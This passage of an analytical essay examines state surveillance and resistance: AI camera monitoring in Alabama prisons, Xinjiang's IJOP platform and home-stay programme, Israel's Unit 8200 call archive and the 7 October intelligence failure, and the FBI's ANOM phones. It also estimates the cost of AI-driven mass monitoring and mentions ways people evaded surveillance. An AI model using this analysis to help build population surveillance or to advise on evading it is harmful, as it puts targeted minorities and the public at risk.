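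Even with full control of phones, the department would not have known what the gang and religious leaders said to each other in person. In 2026 LEO began selling a second product, Verus Vision AI, that analyses footage from a prison's existing cameras. The company says it can detect crowds forming and map who spends time with whom, according to Biometric Update's *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior*. Such a map would show if leaders of rival groups suddenly started meeting. But without microphones, staff could not tell whether the leaders were planning a strike or a truce that officials would welcome, and in Alabama the meetings produced both.

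The cameras might weaken a strike more by saving labour. LEO estimates that automated counting and monitoring could free 37.6 million staff hours a year in American prisons. If Alabama's officers had spent less time counting prisoners in 2022, some could have worked in the kitchens, and the department could have held out more easily even if the strike had surprised it.

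## Xinjiang: checkpoints, phone searches and officials in the home

Alabama's prison officials could record calls on the official phones but could not hear what prisoners told each other in the dormitories. In Xinjiang, in north-western China, the authorities check people's phones, faces and journeys, and have sent officials to stay in their homes. Nobody else has come as close to using all three powers on a whole population.

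The main targets are about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Some Uyghurs have wanted independence, and many resented discrimination in hiring. The government blamed people from Xinjiang for a 2013 car attack in Beijing that killed three bystanders and a knife attack the next year that killed 31 people, according to Mint's *China’s most controversial region has become a showcase for its commercial ambitions*. A "strike hard" campaign against terrorism began in 2014. According to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026), it became far harsher after August 2016, when Chen Quanguo, the former Communist Party chief in Tibet, took over Xinjiang.

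### What the police platform recorded

The police combine their data in the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP, which a state-owned military contractor built. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) gives the most detailed description of how it works. The organisation obtained the phone app that officers used to communicate with the platform, and a Berlin security firm reverse-engineered it. The researchers had no password and never connected to the servers, so they could see what officers had to enter but not how the central system made its decisions.

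The platform collected data from cameras, some with facial recognition or night vision, and from sensors that picked up the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. It also received records from checkpoints, housing compounds, schools, electricity meters and parcel deliveries. From July 2016 drivers had to swipe an identity card to buy petrol, which gave the platform another record of who was driving which car.

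The authorities could match all of this to a person's national identity number. They also collected fingerprints, iris scans, DNA and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65, so they had the kind of register that South Africa's bureau never managed to build. At some checkpoints, machines called data doors secretly copied the identifying numbers of people's phones as their owners walked through. In 2018 one stood at the entrance to the Aq Mosque in Urumqi, the regional capital.

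Reading messages took more work. Police stopped people on the street to plug in and search their phones. One man got his phone back after five minutes without learning what the officers had looked for. The app listed 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many of the VPNs that people use to get around censorship.

### The 36 types of people

The app had a menu of 36 "person types" for officers to watch for:

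| Reason for attention | Examples |
|---|---|
| Religion | Unofficial imams; people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm" |
| Earlier punishment | Former security prisoners and their families; anyone sent for political education |
| Travel | People back from abroad; people who had moved into or out of the area |
| Connections | Relatives of someone sentenced to death; people linked to someone abroad or on the run |
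| Household | Abnormal electricity use; more children than the law allowed |
| Missing information | People who gave up their smartphones; people who seldom used the front door |

The last type was "other". Most of the behaviour was legal, and Human Rights Watch found that much of it had no clear connection to terrorism.

### What happened after a flag

Much of the platform seems to have run on simple rules, such as flagging a car when the driver was not its registered owner. For high electricity use, the process went like this:

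1. The platform sent an officer an alert with the person's details, the meter reading and the dates of the unusual use.
2. The officer investigated and chose a reason from a menu, such as new appliances, building work, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, or no explanation.
3. The officer recorded whether the police should investigate further, and why.

Other alerts also required the officer to search the person's phone or record details of their car, bank account, relatives and internet accounts. At a checkpoint, officers could receive instructions through the app to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them at once.

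The app scored officers' performance and recorded where they were when they submitted information. Officials whom the authorities considered disloyal could be detained themselves, especially those from ethnic minorities. The conductor who barely glanced at Frederick Douglass's papers was not monitored in this way.

The platform also flagged people because of their relatives. Opening a new phone account, for example, could lead to questions for the rest of the family. One suspicious relative was enough, whereas the earlier example required two suspicious contacts. If 1% of people are under suspicion and everyone has 20 relatives, about 18% of people have a suspect in the family. The real share would be lower because suspects cluster in families.

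According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and criminally detained another 706, about two-thirds in total. This rate is a poor measure of the platform's accuracy, because officials were detaining people for things that were not crimes.

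### Why missing data counted

The platform treated gaps in its records as suspicious. Otherwise, people could avoid monitoring by leaving their phones switched off, borrowing a car or no longer talking to the neighbours, and those with the most to hide would disappear from the records first. At least seven of the 36 types involved missing or inconsistent information, including a household with a different number of people than it had reported.

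The platform also sent officers to look for phones, identity cards and vehicles that had gone "off-grid", meaning that it had lost track of them. The menus of explanations included ordinary reasons, such as a car being under repair or the owner of an identity card being in hospital. They also included political education, so the platform could apparently lose track of people because the state had locked them up.

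A precaution could also create a new mismatch between a phone's user and its registered owner. Aylin, a student abroad, told Human Rights Watch that police had accused her mother of lying about how long she had had her phone number. Frightened, her mother used her son's identity card to get a new SIM card, then called Aylin from the new number. Two days later the authorities detained mother and son.

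Following up every gap takes a lot of labour. If one in 1,000 of the 13 million people's phones went silent on a given day, officers would have 13,000 cases to check, in addition to any involving cars, electricity meters or relatives. One official complained that colleagues had worked so hard for the platform that their eyes were red.

### Officials in the home

None of the platform's known sensors could pick up a conversation at dinner. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials from government agencies, state companies and public institutions to visit and monitor residents. If they all served at once, there was one official for every 65 Turkic Muslims, compared with one Stasi employee for every 180 East Germans.

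In October 2016 the authorities started a related campaign called "Becoming Family", which required officials to stay regularly in Muslim homes. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that families could refuse. The officials entered information about the household into apps that fed the platform. They could also see things that a meter or a phone would not record, such as whether someone prayed or stopped talking when an official walked in.

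An official staying with a family cannot be in every room every night, but the family doesn't know what he has noticed or what a child has told him. Former residents said they avoided saying anything substantial even to relatives and neighbours. The visits could therefore suppress conversations even when no official was present.

A data door at a mosque could show who had gone in but not what they said, so the authorities also treated unauthorised preaching as suspicious and restricted religious practice. When the Wall Street Journal visited Kashgar's Id Kah Mosque in 2026, some of the only visitors were tourists from China's Han majority, according to Mint. One visit can't show how many people pray there during the week, but if worshippers avoid a mosque, they can't easily organise there.

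### Camps, prisons and labour

Human Rights Watch estimates that the state sent up to one million people to camps, or about one in 13 of the Turkic Muslim population. By late 2018 the US government's estimate was at least 800,000 and possibly more than two million.

Courts sent many others to prison. According to the Xinjiang Victims Database's *Life after prison?* (2026), the region has nearly 60 prisons, the average term is close to ten years, and there have been no mass releases. Officials often used copied evidence or punished people for things they had done decades earlier. The same group estimates that more than 140,000 children in southern Xinjiang were separated from their parents in 2017 and 2018, largely because of detention.

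Removing so many people would normally be expensive for a government that needed their work. But the central government supports the region, with transfers of about $55 billion last year, and the state has also imposed forced labour on Uyghurs. The platform let the authorities keep some people in camps, confine others to their home district, and still allow others to travel to work. This eased the conflict that South Africa's government had faced between keeping people out and letting workers in.

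### Pei's case for labour over technology

The political scientist Minxin Pei thinks China's surveillance depends mainly on people and organisation. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he estimated that the most common kind of informer, the *xinxiyuan*, makes up 0.7 to 1.1% of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. That density is slightly below the Stasi's. The estimate covers all of China, not just Xinjiang, and excludes informers the police recruit themselves.

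Pei points out that somebody has to confirm where a person on a watchlist is, and that around politically sensitive dates a team of five may watch one important target. The Communist Party can get help from universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees because it influences people's jobs and prospects. Another government could buy the cameras, but the purchase would not give it a party with that influence.

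Pei also thinks technology is easy to evade. In *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024), he suggests wearing a mask to evade cameras and wrapping a phone in aluminium foil, whereas people don't know which of their colleagues are informers. In Xinjiang, though, foil could make a phone go off-grid and prompt an officer to visit the owner's home. This response depends on human labour, so the example supports Pei's emphasis on people but weakens his claim that technology is easy to evade.

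The informer estimate is weaker evidence of how the work is divided. Only about 3% of the information from *xinxiyuan* concerns dissidents and other supposed enemies, and the rest is general news about society. Pei's evidence comes mainly from local government yearbooks, which record the recruitment of informers better than the performance of secret software. He acknowledges that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part operates.

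Pei also warned that the system could be overwhelmed if another 1% of the population, or 14 million people, caused trouble. He estimated that two national watchlists already covered 7.3 to 12.7 million. Watching each of the additional 14 million with a team of five would take 70 million people, although most would not be watched that closely. In Xinjiang, the state locked up much more than 1% of the population, so it did not have to follow all of those people.

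### How much of the work AI does now

The app that Human Rights Watch analysed dates from November 2017, and the organisation's interviews describe roughly the same period. Since then, the camps have mostly closed, but prisons and detention centres remain and surveillance has grown, according to WBUR's *How China is breaking apart Uyghurs and their culture* (2026). The 2017 app therefore cannot show which rules the police use today, or whether officials still stay in homes as often.

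More recent purchasing records show that the authorities kept buying surveillance technology. C4ADS, a research group in Washington, searched 112,077 records from Xinjiang dated September 2020 to April 2025 (Tatlow and Feng, 2026, *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*). It flagged 368 contracts that contained at least two surveillance terms (Introvigne, 2026, *The Paper Trail of Repression*). Police were the listed buyers in only 55. The total is probably too low, because the government may not publish its most sensitive contracts.

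AI now does some of the video monitoring. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* describes new cameras that send alerts when a crowd forms and allow the plain-language searches mentioned earlier. Pei told the Financial Times that the older network was reactive and of little use for predicting the intentions of people not already on a watchlist. Crowd alerts partly address that weakness, but they arrive only after people have started to gather.

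Adding AI to the existing cameras is also much cheaper than installing them was. China spent about 300 billion yuan on the first generation of cameras, whereas the new tenders cost roughly 1 to 10 million yuan per district, according to The Insider's *FT*. If all of China's nearly 3,000 county-level areas spent 10 million, the total would be about 30 billion yuan, a tenth of the original cost. Pei's argument that high technology doesn't save money still applies to the cameras themselves, which need constant cleaning and repair.

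AI now does much of the work of online censorship, according to The Strategist. But *The party's AI* (2025), a study by the Australian policy institute ASPI, found that AI had not replaced human censors. Low-paid workers still train and correct the systems, and people make the political judgements.

Minority languages are harder to monitor with AI because commercial Chinese models handle them poorly. China has about 12 million Uyghurs, too few to interest most companies, so the state funds the work. A national laboratory set up in Beijing in 2023 develops language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. It aims to build a platform that analyses text, sound and video, follows public opinion and gives officials early warning. These published aims are good evidence of what the state wants, but they don't show that the platform already works across Xinjiang.

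Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, think AI is weaker at policing minority languages than many people assume. A new law requires schools to teach mainly in Mandarin and forbids parents from instilling ideas harmful to "ethnic unity". Enforcing it would require far more monitoring of minority languages, yet the models they tested would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian. This shows that the models' filters were poor, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could understand a private conversation, since writing hate speech in Kazakh requires some ability in the language.

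If a model could understand spoken Uyghur well, using it to listen to all 12 million Uyghurs would cost about $70 million a year at the prices used earlier, plus the cost of microphones. The state developed speech recognition for Uyghur and six other minority languages in 2019 and 2020. It is not known whether the state uses such tools to listen inside homes.

The government uses both people and machines. Secrecy rules that took effect in Xinjiang in March 2026 require AI monitoring of information flows as well as liaison officers in local party branches, according to the advocacy group HRIC (2026). Tibetan Review's *China exporting its surveillance state to others to help entrench their power* (2026) reports that police still visit minority homes to promote party policies. Pei's argument holds up best for visiting, questioning and frightening people, but it is out of date for much of the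 reading and video searching that people used to do.

### Which escape routes closed, and why

Monitoring did most to stop *forgery*. Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, used to pass checkpoints outside her home precinct by acting like a wealthy Han student who had forgotten her identity card. The trick worked because guards made exceptions for people who looked Han and well off. In the summer of 2019 she forgot to pretend and put her card on the scanner at a shopping mall. An alarm went off when she looked into the camera, according to ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020). C4ADS's search terms include one for a system that identifies non-Han people and sounds an alarm automatically, which would remove some of the guards' discretion if it worked.

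Tracking and authentication also made it hard to travel without permission. One man released from a camp found that his card set off alarms at checkpoints whenever he tried to leave his area. The police eventually let him leave, so officials could still make exceptions, but he could not pass the checkpoints unnoticed. Fleeing abroad is harder still, because the authorities control passports and some foreign governments, including Thailand's, have sent Uyghurs back.

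Monitoring and punishment together made written messages dangerous. A phone search could reveal a forbidden app, but much of the fear came from not knowing what was forbidden. One woman told Human Rights Watch that her husband had explained to police that WhatsApp came installed on his phone. She sent him the receipt to prove where he had bought the phone, but police still took him to a camp. Anyone who saw this happen had reason to delete even harmless messages.

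Unsupervised gatherings depended on places with poor sensor coverage. Tracking could show who had met, and home visits left people fewer places where they could expect privacy. But a few relatives could still talk after an official had left. The threat of detention probably did more than tracking or visits to stop those conversations from becoming plans, because one careless remark could endanger everyone in the room.

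Some news still spread by word of mouth. Yalkun Uluyol, who lives in London, learned through intermediaries that his father had received a 16-year sentence for having relatives abroad. Organising a strike or an escape would require more people to pass on more dangerous information than news about one family does, and to trust each other to act on it. Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026) recommends discussing sensitive subjects face to face, but warns that individual precautions offer activists in Xinjiang little protection.

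The state has tried to follow these networks abroad. Uyghur Australians interviewed for Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2026) said officials monitored their calls to relatives. Some had to report their daily activities when they visited Xinjiang. Police interrogated one visitor more than a dozen times and asked for the addresses of prominent Uyghurs in Australia. Family visits can carry news out of Xinjiang, but they can also give police information about the people abroad who receive it.

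Detention seems to have mattered most in deterring open refusal. In November 2022, after a fire in a locked-down apartment block in Urumqi killed at least ten people, residents, most of them Han, protested in the streets against COVID restrictions. Protests then spread to Shanghai and other cities, and Pei told Cheung that they caught Beijing by surprise. The Han protesters lived in the same city as the Uyghurs, and Human Rights Watch had found that the platform collected data on everyone in Xinjiang. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Han protesters were less closely watched than Uyghurs and had different grievances. But they also had much less reason to expect that joining a protest would put them and their relatives in a camp or prison for years.

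## Gaza: mass phone interception and the attack of 7 October 2023

When a phone went silent in Xinjiang, the police could send an officer to its owner's door. Israel had no officers in Gaza to send, because it had withdrawn from the territory in 2005 and Hamas, a Palestinian Islamist movement with an armed wing, governed it. But Israel controlled much of the telephone infrastructure that Palestinians used, so it could listen from outside. The Israeli army was still unprepared on 7 October 2023, when thousands of attackers led by Hamas crossed the border, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

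### A million calls an hour

Unit 8200 intercepts communications for the Israeli army, much as the National Security Agency does for the United States. For years it could store the calls of only tens of thousands of Palestinians, and had to identify them as suspects first. A joint investigation published in August 2025 in +972 Magazine (*Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*) and The Guardian (*‘A million calls an hour’*) described how the unit came to store the calls of millions. It drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence.

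The project began after a wave of stabbings in 2015 by young Palestinians who had no organisation behind them. Many were teenagers unknown to the security services. Yossi Sariel, then an intelligence officer responsible for the West Bank, later wrote that an attacker sometimes didn't know a day ahead that he would attack. An officer who served under Sariel described Sariel's response as "tracking everyone, all the time". The unit built a system called "noisy message", which scanned text messages in the West Bank for suspicious words and rated how dangerous each message was.

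Sariel took command of Unit 8200 in 2021 and wanted to do the same for phone calls. Recordings take up far more space than texts, so he went to Microsoft. From 2022 the unit stored calls in a separate area of the company's Azure cloud. Its officers described the aim as "a million calls an hour". If sustained around the clock, that would be 24 million calls a day, or about five for each Palestinian in Gaza and the West Bank.

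The unit usually kept recordings of calls for about a month, so an officer who became interested in someone could listen to what that person had said three weeks earlier. The Stasi could tap a line only after somebody had identified it as a target.

By July 2025 Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of the data may have belonged to other units. In a later Guardian report, quoted in *Big Tech and Military* (2025), Davies and Abraham wrote that the call archive held up to 8,000 terabytes. At the same ratio, that is about 140 million hours of audio. One person listening for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 70,000 years to hear it all.

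The unit therefore needed software to search the calls. A reservist told the London Review of Books that around 2020 wiretaps were giving way to speech-to-text programs and searchable databases. The unit was also training a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel is building a ChatGPT-like tool weaponizing surveillance of Palestinians*. The Jerusalem Post reports that the training data contained about 100 billion words and that the model was still in training in late 2024. So in October 2023 the unit had transcripts and word searches but probably no AI that could follow a conversation.

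Several officers said the archive had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks, a claim outsiders cannot check. One said the army also used it to find an excuse when it wanted to arrest someone in the West Bank but lacked a good enough reason. According to the officers, those planning an airstrike in Gaza used the archive to examine the calls of people near the target. The campaign in Gaza had killed more than 60,000 people by August 2025.

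### Microsoft withdraws some services

In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the army used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the investigation appeared, the company opened a formal review and noted that its terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians (Microsoft, 2025). On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the military's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services (*Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft disabled specific storage and AI subscriptions but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

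Microsoft promises not to read its customers' data, so the reviewers had looked only at the company's own business records. The promise also makes it hard for Microsoft to discover what a customer is doing, and Smith thanked the Guardian for information the company could not have obtained itself.

The unit seems to have lost its supplier but kept its recordings. According to *Israel/OPT* (Davies and Abraham, 2025), it moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the first report and reportedly planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. One intelligence source said that buying its own servers would have been cheaper. The army maintains that Microsoft never worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Smith's account. Microsoft finished its inquiry in June 2026 without changing its factual findings and promised tighter controls on national security work, according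 to *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026).

### What Israel never collected

Before 7 October, Israel failed in three ways, each of which can cause a controller to miss a plan. It didn't collect some of the evidence, it left some of what it collected unread, and it didn't believe some of what it read.

Hamas knew that Unit 8200 listened to Gaza's phones. Jones and Pinfold (2025), in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, think Hamas members probably exploited this by saying on the phone what Israeli listeners expected to hear. If so, the serious planning took place elsewhere, while the monitored calls reassured the listeners. This is an inference, but it fits the Israeli army's finding that Hamas deceived it for years.

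Zitun writes in *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* that Yahya Sinwar, who led Hamas in Gaza, believed success depended on total surprise. Fighters could train for an invasion without knowing when or whether it would happen, so the leaders could train many people and keep the date to themselves. About 5,000 attackers crossed the border. If all of them had known the date and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it away, it would have had a 0.7% chance of staying secret, compared with 98% if only 20 people had known.

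Hamas came close to carrying out the plan at least twice in the two years before the attack, and Israeli intelligence didn't notice either time, according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*.

Some gaps in the monitoring were Israel's own choice. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) found that officials had moved intelligence resources away from Gaza because they considered Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank more dangerous. About a year before the attack, Unit 8200 stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios as a "waste of effort", according to JNS's *IDF stopped monitoring Hamas handheld radios, among other intel failures*, which cites the New York Times. The call archive also mainly covered the West Bank at first. An intelligence officer told +972 that enthusiasm for storing Gaza's calls grew after the war began,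 so the archive may have held fewer of them in 2023 than its later size suggests.

### What nobody read in time

After the 2014 Gaza war, Unit 8200 helped build an alarm that combined signals about who was preparing an attack, where and when. According to The Times of Israel's *Military Intelligence alert system poorly maintained in lead up to October 7*, former officers told Israel's Channel 12 that the alarm was out of order most of the time under Sariel. The army defended Sariel's record and said it was still investigating.

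The day before the attack, one of the unit's bases received an alert about unusual activity around a weapons store in northern Gaza. Staff emailed it onward instead of phoning. It was a Friday and the eve of a holiday, and the email apparently went unread (Israel National News attributes this to Channel 12 as well). That night one of the unit's collection systems broke down. Technicians had it working again at 5 a.m., an hour and a half before the attack began.

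Other information reached some officers but not the ones who needed it. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for invading southern Israel and code-named it Jericho Wall. Herzi Halevi, the army's chief of staff, said he first heard of it after the war had started. The head of the operations division was never briefed on it, according to Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan*. Some senior officers saw the 2022 version but did not learn that intelligence had found the core of the plan in 2018. People familiar with the army's review think commanders might have asked for more troops if they had known how long Hamas had been working on the plan.

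### What commanders did not believe

Most of the published evidence concerns warnings that somebody read and dismissed:

| When | What Israel had | How officers interpreted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | An early version of the invasion plan | Unrealistic |
| Spring 2022 | A detailed version of about 40 pages | Something Hamas aspired to but could not yet do |
| Summer 2023 | An exercise that matched the plan, and other training that soldiers watched on border cameras | Practice to maintain skills and morale |
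| September 2023 | A review by "red teams" appointed to challenge the usual view | Sinwar did not want escalation |
| Shortly before the attack | Newly activated SIM cards | Much the same had happened a year earlier |

The summer exercise led to an argument in emails that the New York Times obtained. According to its report, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Israel knew Hamas' attack plan more than a year ago*, a veteran analyst in Unit 8200 wrote that the exercise fully matched the captured plan, down to a verse from the Quran. A colonel praised the analysis but called the scenario "totally imaginative" and suggested waiting patiently. Some colleagues sided with the analyst. But no one in the emails predicted that war was close, and the analyst did not dispute the general view that Sinwar wanted to avoid one.

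This helps to explain why two findings seem to contradict each other. One of the army's inquiries found that nobody, even at the lowest level, had detected any sign of the attack in advance, according to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. A panel of retired officers later concluded that the army had held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence", i24NEWS reports. The findings could both be right if the first referred only to the date of the attack. A few junior analysts warned that Hamas was able and determined to carry out the plan, but nobody warned that it would do so that Saturday.

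A sensible comparison may have misled the agents who discounted the SIM card activations. Michigan Public (2025) reports that they did so because a similar number a year earlier had led to nothing. But Zitun writes that Hamas had first meant to invade during the Jewish High Holidays of 2022, about a year earlier. If the earlier activations were part of those preparations, the agents took a postponed attack as evidence that the signal was harmless. This is only a possibility, because Ynet puts the near-launches around spring holidays.

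Commanders also found the plan hard to believe because of its size. The worst case the army's southern command had considered was about 70 attackers entering at two places. The army believed Hamas was deterred and cared more about governing Gaza than about fighting. Hamas had negotiated permits for Gazans to work in Israel, which officials took as a sign that it wanted calm.

Jones and Pinfold trace this belief to the prime minister's office, whose policy relied on containing Hamas. They argue that intelligence officers censored reports that contradicted the belief. Benjamin Netanyahu denies having had such a strategy.

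Mass interception may have strengthened the belief. Military intelligence thought it "knew everything", and an organisation that hears millions of calls can easily take an absence of alarming ones as evidence that nothing is happening. Two former officers told the Washington Post that the emphasis on technology had eroded the unit's "culture of warning". But Israel had no archive of calls in 1973, when Egypt and Syria surprised it after its intelligence officers had convinced themselves that an attack was years away.

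### Replaying the attack with AI that reads everything

At the prices used earlier, transcribing 140 million hours of calls at one cent an hour would cost $1.4 million, and reading the transcripts would cost about $170,000. Processing Arabic might cost somewhat more, but money would not have been the obstacle.

An AI that read the army's own email as well as monitoring Gaza's calls would have corrected most of the second failure. It could have phoned someone about the Friday email and reported that the alarm was broken. It could also have shown officers the 2018 plan whenever they opened the 2022 one, so they would know the project wasn't new.

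AI monitoring would have left most of the first failure in place, because it could not read a conversation between two people in a room without a microphone (though a phone supplied by the police may provide one). The handheld radios are an exception, because the unit stopped listening to them to save effort, and AI greatly reduces that effort. This encourages a controller to collect things that weren't worth a person's time. But if Hamas was staging calls for its listeners, reading more of them would also have produced more false reassurance.

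Tracking might have helped on the night before the attack, when Hamas members disappeared into tunnels. Israeli intelligence saw some of this but didn't take it as a serious warning. Authentication would have added little, since Israel needed to learn what Hamas intended rather than who its members were.

Whether AI would have repaired the third failure depends partly on what commanders asked it. If a commander asks whether Hamas will invade this week, the answer will nearly always be no, and it will nearly always be right. But sending more troops can be worthwhile even when an invasion is unlikely. Suppose reinforcing the border for a week would prevent a loss 200 times as great as the burden of reinforcing it. Then it is worth doing whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 0.5%. The army's inquiries counted at least ten warning signs in two years. At that ratio, the total burden of reinforcing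 for a week after each of ten signs would have been a twentieth of the loss.

These numbers are invented. Troops were also scarce around Gaza, where Jones and Pinfold report only two battalions, compared with 32 in the West Bank. Even so, an estimate of 2% might have led to a more useful discussion than the word "imaginative" did.

The need to keep sources secret would still have been a problem, because people soon learn what a controller can read if it responds to everything it reads. According to the BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians*, the army hesitated to raise its alert level that night partly to protect valuable sources.

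### Would an AI analyst share its makers' assumptions?

An AI analyst could have learned to expect restraint from Hamas, as the officers did. If its training data included staged calls, it would have learned from those too. Its makers would have graded its practice answers against their own assessments, and in 2022 they would probably have marked a prediction of mass invasion as a mistake. Events would have seemed to support them, because each time Hamas prepared an attack and postponed it, the record showed a warning followed by no attack. A model that learned from those outcomes would have rated an attack as less likely as the danger grew.

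A model from outside the army might not have done much better. Jones and Pinfold mention that the producers of *Fauda*, an Israeli television drama about undercover soldiers, rejected as implausible a script in which Hamas fighters stormed the Gaza fence. If the belief was that widespread, a model trained on public writing would have learned it too.

AI does have some advantages over a junior analyst. It doesn't risk a promotion by arguing against the official view, and it can do so as often as asked. The army could also have given one copy of a model the captured plan and the reports of training exercises, and given a second copy the same material plus the army's own past assessments. A large difference between their answers would have shown that the assessments were strongly influencing the conclusion. Neither this comparison nor asking more copies would have exposed a bias that the model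 had learned in its own training.

Somebody must also be willing to take an AI's answer seriously. The red teams of September 2023 had orders to question the belief that Hamas was deterred, and they mostly agreed with it. If an AI had disagreed, a commander could have dismissed its answer by saying it was only following his order to argue the other side.

Roni Numa, the retired general who leads the army's review of how it handled Jericho Wall, blames too much trust in machines. In Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened*, he said he was shocked that serious people thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who understood Arabic and the culture. His criticism applies less to current language models, which can interpret what they transcribe. But the army would still need people who know Gaza well enough to notice when the interpretation is wrong. If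 it replaced them to save money, it would have no independent check on the model.

### How far the case applies elsewhere

East Germany's leaders knew who was organising against them and did not use force to stop it, while Israel's commanders were able to use force but did not believe that Hamas would attack. The greater difference is that Hamas was an armed organisation running its own territory. It could train in view of Israeli cameras because Israel could not arrest the participants without fighting its way in. Nat Turner's men could not have rehearsed their revolt in front of the patrol, even if the patrollers had doubted that they would carry it out. A workforce that lives among its controllers would therefore gain much less from their disbelief. It could still plan in person and tell only a few people the date, if it could find somewhere unmonitored to talk.

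Israel also did not depend on Gaza's labour the way slaveholders depended on the people they enslaved. The West Bank, where soldiers can arrest people at home, is a closer parallel to the other cases. But the attacks that interception prevented there are secret, so outsiders cannot compare them with the 7 October attack, which it missed.

Much of the evidence about 7 October comes from the army's investigations of itself and from anonymous officials, some of whom had reason to blame others. The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF’s handling of intel* reports that the panel of retired officers found many of the army's inquiries inadequate and noted that none had examined how the army handled the captured plan. Numa's review of that question covers only the military. It is also unclear whether Netanyahu knew of the plan. Ynet reports that information about it reached him in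 2018, but Jones and Pinfold wrote in 2025 that no evidence had emerged that political leaders knew. Three years after the attack, Israel still had no state commission of inquiry. In *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026), critics said the delay made it more likely that evidence would be lost and testimony confused.

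## When the controller supplies the phone, the assistant or the contact

Hamas could mislead the people listening to its calls because it knew they were listening. Drug traffickers who bought ANOM phones between 2018 and 2021 for protection from the police could not do the same, because they didn't know the FBI was running the phone company.

Slave patrols, the Stasi and Unit 8200 were mostly outside the conversations they monitored and had to find ways to get the messages. A controller that supplies the phone, its software or a member of a group chat has an easier job, because people give it their messages themselves.

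### How ANOM worked

In 2018 the FBI arrested the head of Phantom Secure, a company that sold stripped-down encrypted phones to criminals. According to Lawfare's *Legal Tetris and the FBI’s ANOM Program*, a man who had distributed those phones was working on a replacement. He let the FBI take it over in the hope of a shorter sentence for other crimes.

ANOM phones could not make ordinary calls or send email. The messaging app hid behind a calculator and reached only other ANOM phones. It offered messages that deleted themselves, blurred photos and disguised voices, as the Australian Federal Police's *Operation Ironside* describes. Those features helped against someone who seized the phone, but the police already had a copy of every message:

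1. When a user pressed send, the app created a second message with the same content and some extra data about it, according to the Australian law blog AUSPUBLAW.
2. A master key, attached to each message, let the police decrypt it.
3. If the phone was outside the United States, the copy went to a server abroad, which decrypted it and encrypted it again with a key the FBI knew.
4. The FBI collected it from a second server, also abroad. From October 2019 another country obtained the messages under its own court orders and passed them on.

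Messages from phones inside the United States took a different route, to avoid American privacy law. Australian police checked those for threats to life.

The FBI's harder problem was getting criminals to trust an unknown brand. The informant first gave about 50 phones to three former Phantom Secure distributors. After that, a buyer needed a personal connection or a reputation in the criminal world. Well-known criminals recommended the phones, and most of them presumably believed what they said. The buyers relied on someone they knew to vouch for a stranger, as careful conspirators usually do. This failed because the person vouching had been deceived too, and so didn't have to lie to a friend as an informer does.

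### Twenty-seven million messages

By the time ANOM closed in June 2021, the FBI had read more than 27 million messages from over 12,000 phones, according to American University's *The FBI's Operation Trojan Shield*, though Lawfare gives a lower count of 20 million. Police had arrested more than 800 people when they announced the operation, and 993 by the end of August. Australian police had charged 392 people by August 2024. AAP's *Dozens arrested, assets seized in organised crime sting* reports that a later round of raids brought arrests in South Australia to 164. In October 2025, Australia's High Court unanimously upheld the use of the messages as evidence (University of Queensland, 2025).

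The 993 arrests come to about one for every 12 phones. Australian police counted 1,659 active phones and charged fewer than one person for every four phones. So police had not caught most of the users, even with the text of every message. They still had to work out who was behind each username, build a case and send officers to make the arrest.

Investigators also had far too much to read, with 19 million messages from the Australian phones alone. The FBI built a system called Hola iBot that summarised conversations and mapped users' movements (Cox, *Inside the FBI's Dashboard for Wiretapping the World*). Software also translated messages and looked for signs of crime (AI Inside, *How AI Fueled the ANOM Takedown with Joseph Cox*). Even so, by mid-2021 ANOM had become so popular that it was almost unmanageable, and investigators were in danger of missing a planned murder (Cox, *Inside a Kidnapping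 Planned on the FBI's Secret Chat App*). At the price used earlier for AI reading, 27 million messages of 50 tokens each would cost $135 to read. A current model would make the reading easy, but the police would then have more people to arrest.

False alarms were hardly a problem because so few users were innocent. The FBI sold the phones only to people with criminal connections, and police reported that everyone in the first Australian test used them for crime. American prosecutors went further and treated the use of an ANOM phone as participation in a criminal enterprise. Lawfare argues that relying on criminal buyers limits how often police can repeat the operation, since selling bugged phones to journalists or businesspeople would be much harder to defend.

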